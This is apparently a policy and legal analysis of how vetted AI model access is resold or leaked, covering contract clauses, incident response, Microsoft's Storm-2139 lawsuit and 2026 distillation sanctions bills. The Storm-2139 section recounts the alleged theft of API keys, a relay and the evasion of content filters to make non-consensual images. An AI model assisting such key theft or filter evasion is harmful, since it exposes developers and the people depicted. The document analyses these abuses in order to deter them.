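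Business contracts banned resale long before vetted AI programs existed. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, quotes the ordinary agreement for Azure, the company's cloud service. The agreement lets customers use Azure only for their own business and bars them from renting it out, lending it or using it to host services for others. The ban in OpenAI's addendum is therefore ordinary, but the addendum also imposes a duty to report and unlimited liability.

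Anthropic's rules on who may use vetted access are more detailed, with user limits and separate approvals for client work, but its public terms contain less about the consequences of a breach. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer must accept any extra program terms before getting access, and Anthropic can suspend or end that access with whatever notice those terms provide, which may be none. The public terms don't include an indemnity specific to the programs, so a firm can't compare its risks under the two contracts until Anthropic shows it the program terms.

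### Testing the clauses on three cases

Suppose an engineer at an approved firm accidentally publishes code that contains an API key. The ban on making credentials "available" to third parties is probably broad enough to cover this. But only the firm signed the addendum, so the engineer has to learn the rules from the employer. The threat of penalties does little to prevent accidents, but it has more effect on the engineer's managers, because a firm with unlimited liability has a good reason to pay for short-lived credentials and for software that searches its code for keys.

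The duty to notify is the most useful clause in this case, but the rest of the addendum discourages firms from complying with it. A firm that reports the leak risks suspension without a refund and supplies evidence for a claim against itself. A nervous manager might replace the key and tell nobody, and then OpenAI would never check what the thief had asked. OpenAI could reduce this temptation by promising that if a firm reports an accidental leak within a day, everyone at the firm who wasn't involved will keep their access.

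In the second case, a consultancy with approval for internal work starts using the model for clients. The contract works best here, because the firm is identifiable and has a bank account and staff who would notice losing access. OpenAI doesn't have to show harm. It can ask for the firm's client contracts under clause 5 and end the access if the firm refuses. An honest consultancy can comply by joining OpenAI's partner program for firms that serve customers, and probably will if approval doesn't take months.

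The third case is an anonymous reseller abroad who buys a stolen key and sells requests through a relay. None of the clauses bind the reseller. OpenAI can revoke the key and seek compensation from the firm that lost it, but the reseller keeps the profits.

A front organization falls between the last two cases. It signs everything, but a shell company with no money can't pay an indemnity. Its signature is still useful because a signed false statement may help a prosecutor prove fraud.

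The table gives a rough judgment of each clause's effect.

| Clause | Whom it deters | Who is beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| True and updated answers | Established firms whose work has changed | Fronts that planned to lie |
| Own personnel and approved work | Managers tempted to take on outside clients | Proxy users who hide whom the work is for |
| No sharing or sale | Approved users who might lend or sell a login | Thieves and resellers who never signed |
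| Immediate notice | Firms that know about a leak and would rather hide it | Firms that haven't noticed the leak |
| Suspension without refund | Anyone who needs the model next month | An attacker who already has the exploit |
| Uncapped indemnity | Firms with money or insurance | Shell companies |
| Government ban on resale and proxying | Contractors that want more government work | Someone who steals a contractor's key |

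### The first steps after a suspected transfer

Neither OpenAI's addendum nor Anthropic's public terms set out what happens in the hours after someone reports a leak. A sensible order would be:

1. **Preserve the records.** The developer copies the login history, network addresses, prompts and answers before its normal deletion schedule removes them. The customer saves its own logs too.
2. **Stop the access.** The developer revokes the suspect key or ends the session, and checks whether the same person holds other credentials.
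3. **Notify the people who can act.** These are the customer's administrator and, if the customer came through a cloud company, that company as well.
4. **Trace what the outsider did.** The developer lists the requests made with the credential, reads the answers and works out whom they could harm.
5. **Hear the user.** Someone who didn't order the suspension asks for an explanation and decides what to restore.

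The first two steps should happen within minutes of each other. Revoking a key doesn't normally erase the records, but they may already be scheduled for deletion. According to Microsoft's complaint, its Azure service for OpenAI models stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and stores none for customers it has allowed to switch off abuse monitoring. The keys in that case were in use for at least 53 days, from July 26 to September 17, 2024. If Microsoft had discovered the theft only on the last day, it would have lost the first 23 days of prompts.

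How much access the developer should suspend depends on the kind of transfer. If a key leaked, replacing it is usually enough, and the firm's other testers can keep working. If a tester sold access, the developer should revoke all of that person's access. If the firm looks like a front, the developer should suspend all of its accounts.

If the administrator is the suspect, notifying them would give them time to delete records or invent a client. Both developers could ask every approved organization for a second contact outside the team that uses the model.

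Tracing what an outsider did with a borrowed account matters more for vetted accounts than for ordinary ones. If the outsider used the model to write a website, the developer only needs to close the account. If the model produced a working exploit, the developer should also tell the vulnerable software's maintainers, so they can fix it before the outsider attacks, and warn the target if the prompts name one.

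Microsoft's ordinary procedure is a reasonable model for the hearing. After its reviewers confirm abuse, the company emails the customer and, except in severe or repeated cases, usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem before any suspension. With vetted access, the suspension has to come first because the outsider may still be using the account, so the hearing needs to follow quickly. A firm under suspicion because its key was stolen is also a victim, and it may be the only party that can identify which requests were its own.

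### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A developer can try suing people who never signed its contract, as Microsoft did. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI Service. It found that the keys were stolen, and in December it sued the group, which it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. The court kept the case secret until mid-January 2025, according to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), and Microsoft filed a longer complaint on February 27.

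In that second complaint, Microsoft says the group systematically stole keys from several Azure customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, though Microsoft doesn't know exactly how. It says some members built an image-making tool and a relay that attached the stolen keys to each request, then sold the service with detailed instructions. According to the complaint, buyers used it to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

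The complaint names four people as suppliers of the tools or the relays: Arian Yadegarnia, apparently in Iran, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It also describes a person in Austria and seven users whose names Microsoft didn't know. Three of those users had apparently got in but made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. To avoid complications if there was also a criminal case, Microsoft dropped its claims against someone in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again.

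This case is closer to vetted access than most resale is. Customers had to be eligible to use Azure OpenAI, a "Limited Access" service, and needed further approval to fully control its content filters. It is unclear from the complaint whether any stolen key belonged to a customer with that approval. The group allegedly also had to get around the filters, which would have been easier or unnecessary with a key whose safeguards had been loosened.

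Microsoft made seven legal claims, two of them under the same copyright law. The last column of the table is a judgment about how well each claim would fit a case of resold vetted access.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleged | Fit with resold vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered its computers without authorization and caused losses of at least $5,000 | Good for a stolen key, harder if an approved customer sold it |
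| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (two claims) | They got around the locks on its copyrighted software, and supplied tools for doing so | Possible for a relay that uses stolen keys, doubtful for a proxy user |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Hidden data in the images named Microsoft as their source | Poor for text or code |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | They ran an organized scheme of wire fraud and trade in stolen access | Possible for a large relay, excessive for one seller |
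| Trespass | They used its computers without permission | Possible |
| Interference with contracts | They knowingly disrupted its contracts with customers | Good for an outsider who pays an approved user to break the rules |

Most of these claims are strongest when somebody stole the key. A reseller who bought access from a willing tester could reply that the credential was valid and its holder agreed. The clause against selling capabilities would help the developer argue that the tester had no right to agree. It would also support the interference claim if the reseller knew about the contract.

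Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its access controls, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Collecting that from someone in Iran would be difficult.

Microsoft also asked the court to take a domain and the software running through it out of the defendants' control. The complaint spells the domain's name in two ways, a discrepancy that would matter in a seizure order. The filing records only what Microsoft requested, and no final judgment against the four named people appears to have been reported since.

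The lawsuit did help to identify people. The original complaint listed Yadegarnia only as "Doe 1", and Microsoft says it found the name through its investigation and through discovery, the process by which a party to a lawsuit can demand evidence. Being named in public probably worries a hobbyist in Britain more than it would a professional criminal.

But Microsoft had already stopped the use of those keys months before it sued, by cancelling and replacing them. According to the complaint, the use would otherwise have continued past September 2024. The complaint also alleges that the defendants continued the wider scheme until at least January 2025 and would probably return if they got more keys. For a developer trying to contain a leak, a lawsuit can supplement replacing the keys, but it is slower.

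### The sanctions bills of 2026

Most proposals in Washington concern distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22, 2026, and the White House issued a memorandum on distillation the next day, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the House bill, writes in *Endorsements* (2026) that the State Department would identify foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities. The government would publish a list of these companies and could sanction them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million through 2031.

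On August 5, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim and two colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Unlike the House bill, it also covers people who supply the accounts, whom it calls "fraudulent account network providers".

The BLADE Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the attackers and their suppliers. The department would then have to put those that took part in or facilitated extraction on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies can export to them. The president would have to freeze the American property of everyone identified and forbid Americans to deal with them, unless he certified that a waiver was in the national interest. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), the announcement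 from the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, says the bill would "authorize" such measures, but the bill's text makes them mandatory.

The definition of a supplier is narrow, however. It covers a foreign person who knowingly provides an account to someone whom the developer's *location* restrictions would keep out. A person in Beijing who sells Claude accounts to a Chinese AI company fits easily. Most transfers of vetted access don't, for several reasons:

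- An American who sells a login isn't a foreign person, and neither is anyone located in the United States.
- A criminal in a country where the developer does business is excluded because nobody vetted them, not because of where they are.
- The supplier must also be a "person of concern". This usually means someone based in China, Russia or another designated country, or working under the direction of a company from one. An independent reseller in Vietnam with Chinese customers might not count.

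This leaves out much of the Storm-2139 case. The group's members allegedly sold access that depended on stolen keys, and their customers wanted images rather than material for training a model. Even the defendant in Hong Kong might fall outside the bill, although it treats Hong Kong as part of China.

Part of the gap would be easy to close. The bill's definition of an extraction attack already mentions people who get around identity checks. Adding the same words to the definition of a supplier would cover foreigners who sell vetted accounts to unvetted buyers. Americans don't need to be in a sanctions bill, because developers and prosecutors can already take them to court.

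The bill would also require Commerce to set up a confidential channel for developers to report extraction attacks and account suppliers. Vetted programs could use warnings about known suppliers even when the evidence came from ordinary accounts. Reporting would be voluntary, so the channel's value would depend on how many companies used it.

Neither bill appears to have become law. GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) records that the Senate referred BLADE to its Banking Committee on the day it was introduced, and no later action seems to have been reported. If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even if BLADE passed in December 2026, Commerce would have until about July 2027 to make the first additions to the Entity List.

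### Existing powers and Uren's doubts

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government can already go after resellers who sell China access to American models, without a new law. They call these sales illegal. That is clearly right when a seller uses stolen cards, stolen keys or false identities. It is less clear when someone shares out a subscription they paid for, since breaking a company's terms isn't in itself a crime.

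They have a good point about existing powers, though. The sanctions in the BLADE Act rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents have used for decades to freeze foreigners' property, and the Entity List already exists. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

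Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the Commerce Department was due to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, in June, but the administration delayed the move to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. He regards action against named companies as the most promising deterrent, because a company like Alibaba has American investors and business to lose, but he doubts that the government will accept the damage to its relations with China.

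He is more pessimistic about the resale market itself. He thinks distillation is a by-product of a trade with many other customers, and that their money would sustain the trade even if the AI companies stopped buying. Sellers would adjust to any restriction short of a total ban. He notes that the export controls of June 2026 would probably have stopped distillation of the models they covered, but only because they stopped everyone from using those models.

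Uren is probably right about ordinary access. His description of the market comes from Qian, so it isn't independent evidence, but relays do replace banned accounts quickly, which supports his view. Neither sanctions bill would make a new ordinary account more expensive to create, though frozen payments might hurt the larger sellers.

His argument is much weaker for vetted access. To protect a vetted program, a developer only needs to keep a limited number of known accounts out of the market, not dismantle the whole market. The approved firm is also a named company with something to lose, the kind of target Uren thinks pressure works on. For an American firm, that pressure doesn't depend on relations with Beijing.

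More recent reporting suggests that pressure on large companies can work even in China. In late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that Chinese developers were in serious trouble as the US government and American AI companies clamped down on methods the developers had long relied on. But a criminal who wants one exploit won't care about the Entity List, and doesn't need chips or millions of answers from AI models as these companies do.

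Governments may do more good against criminals by going after credential theft. Uren's newsletter also reports a police operation, coordinated by Europol, against two malicious programs, one of which steals passwords and other login data. The operation took down 326 servers and 142 domains. Such operations protect both vetted and ordinary accounts, and nobody has to prove what the thief meant to do with the model. They probably help only temporarily, since Okta was still finding thousands of unexpired session tokens in stolen data a month or two after this one.
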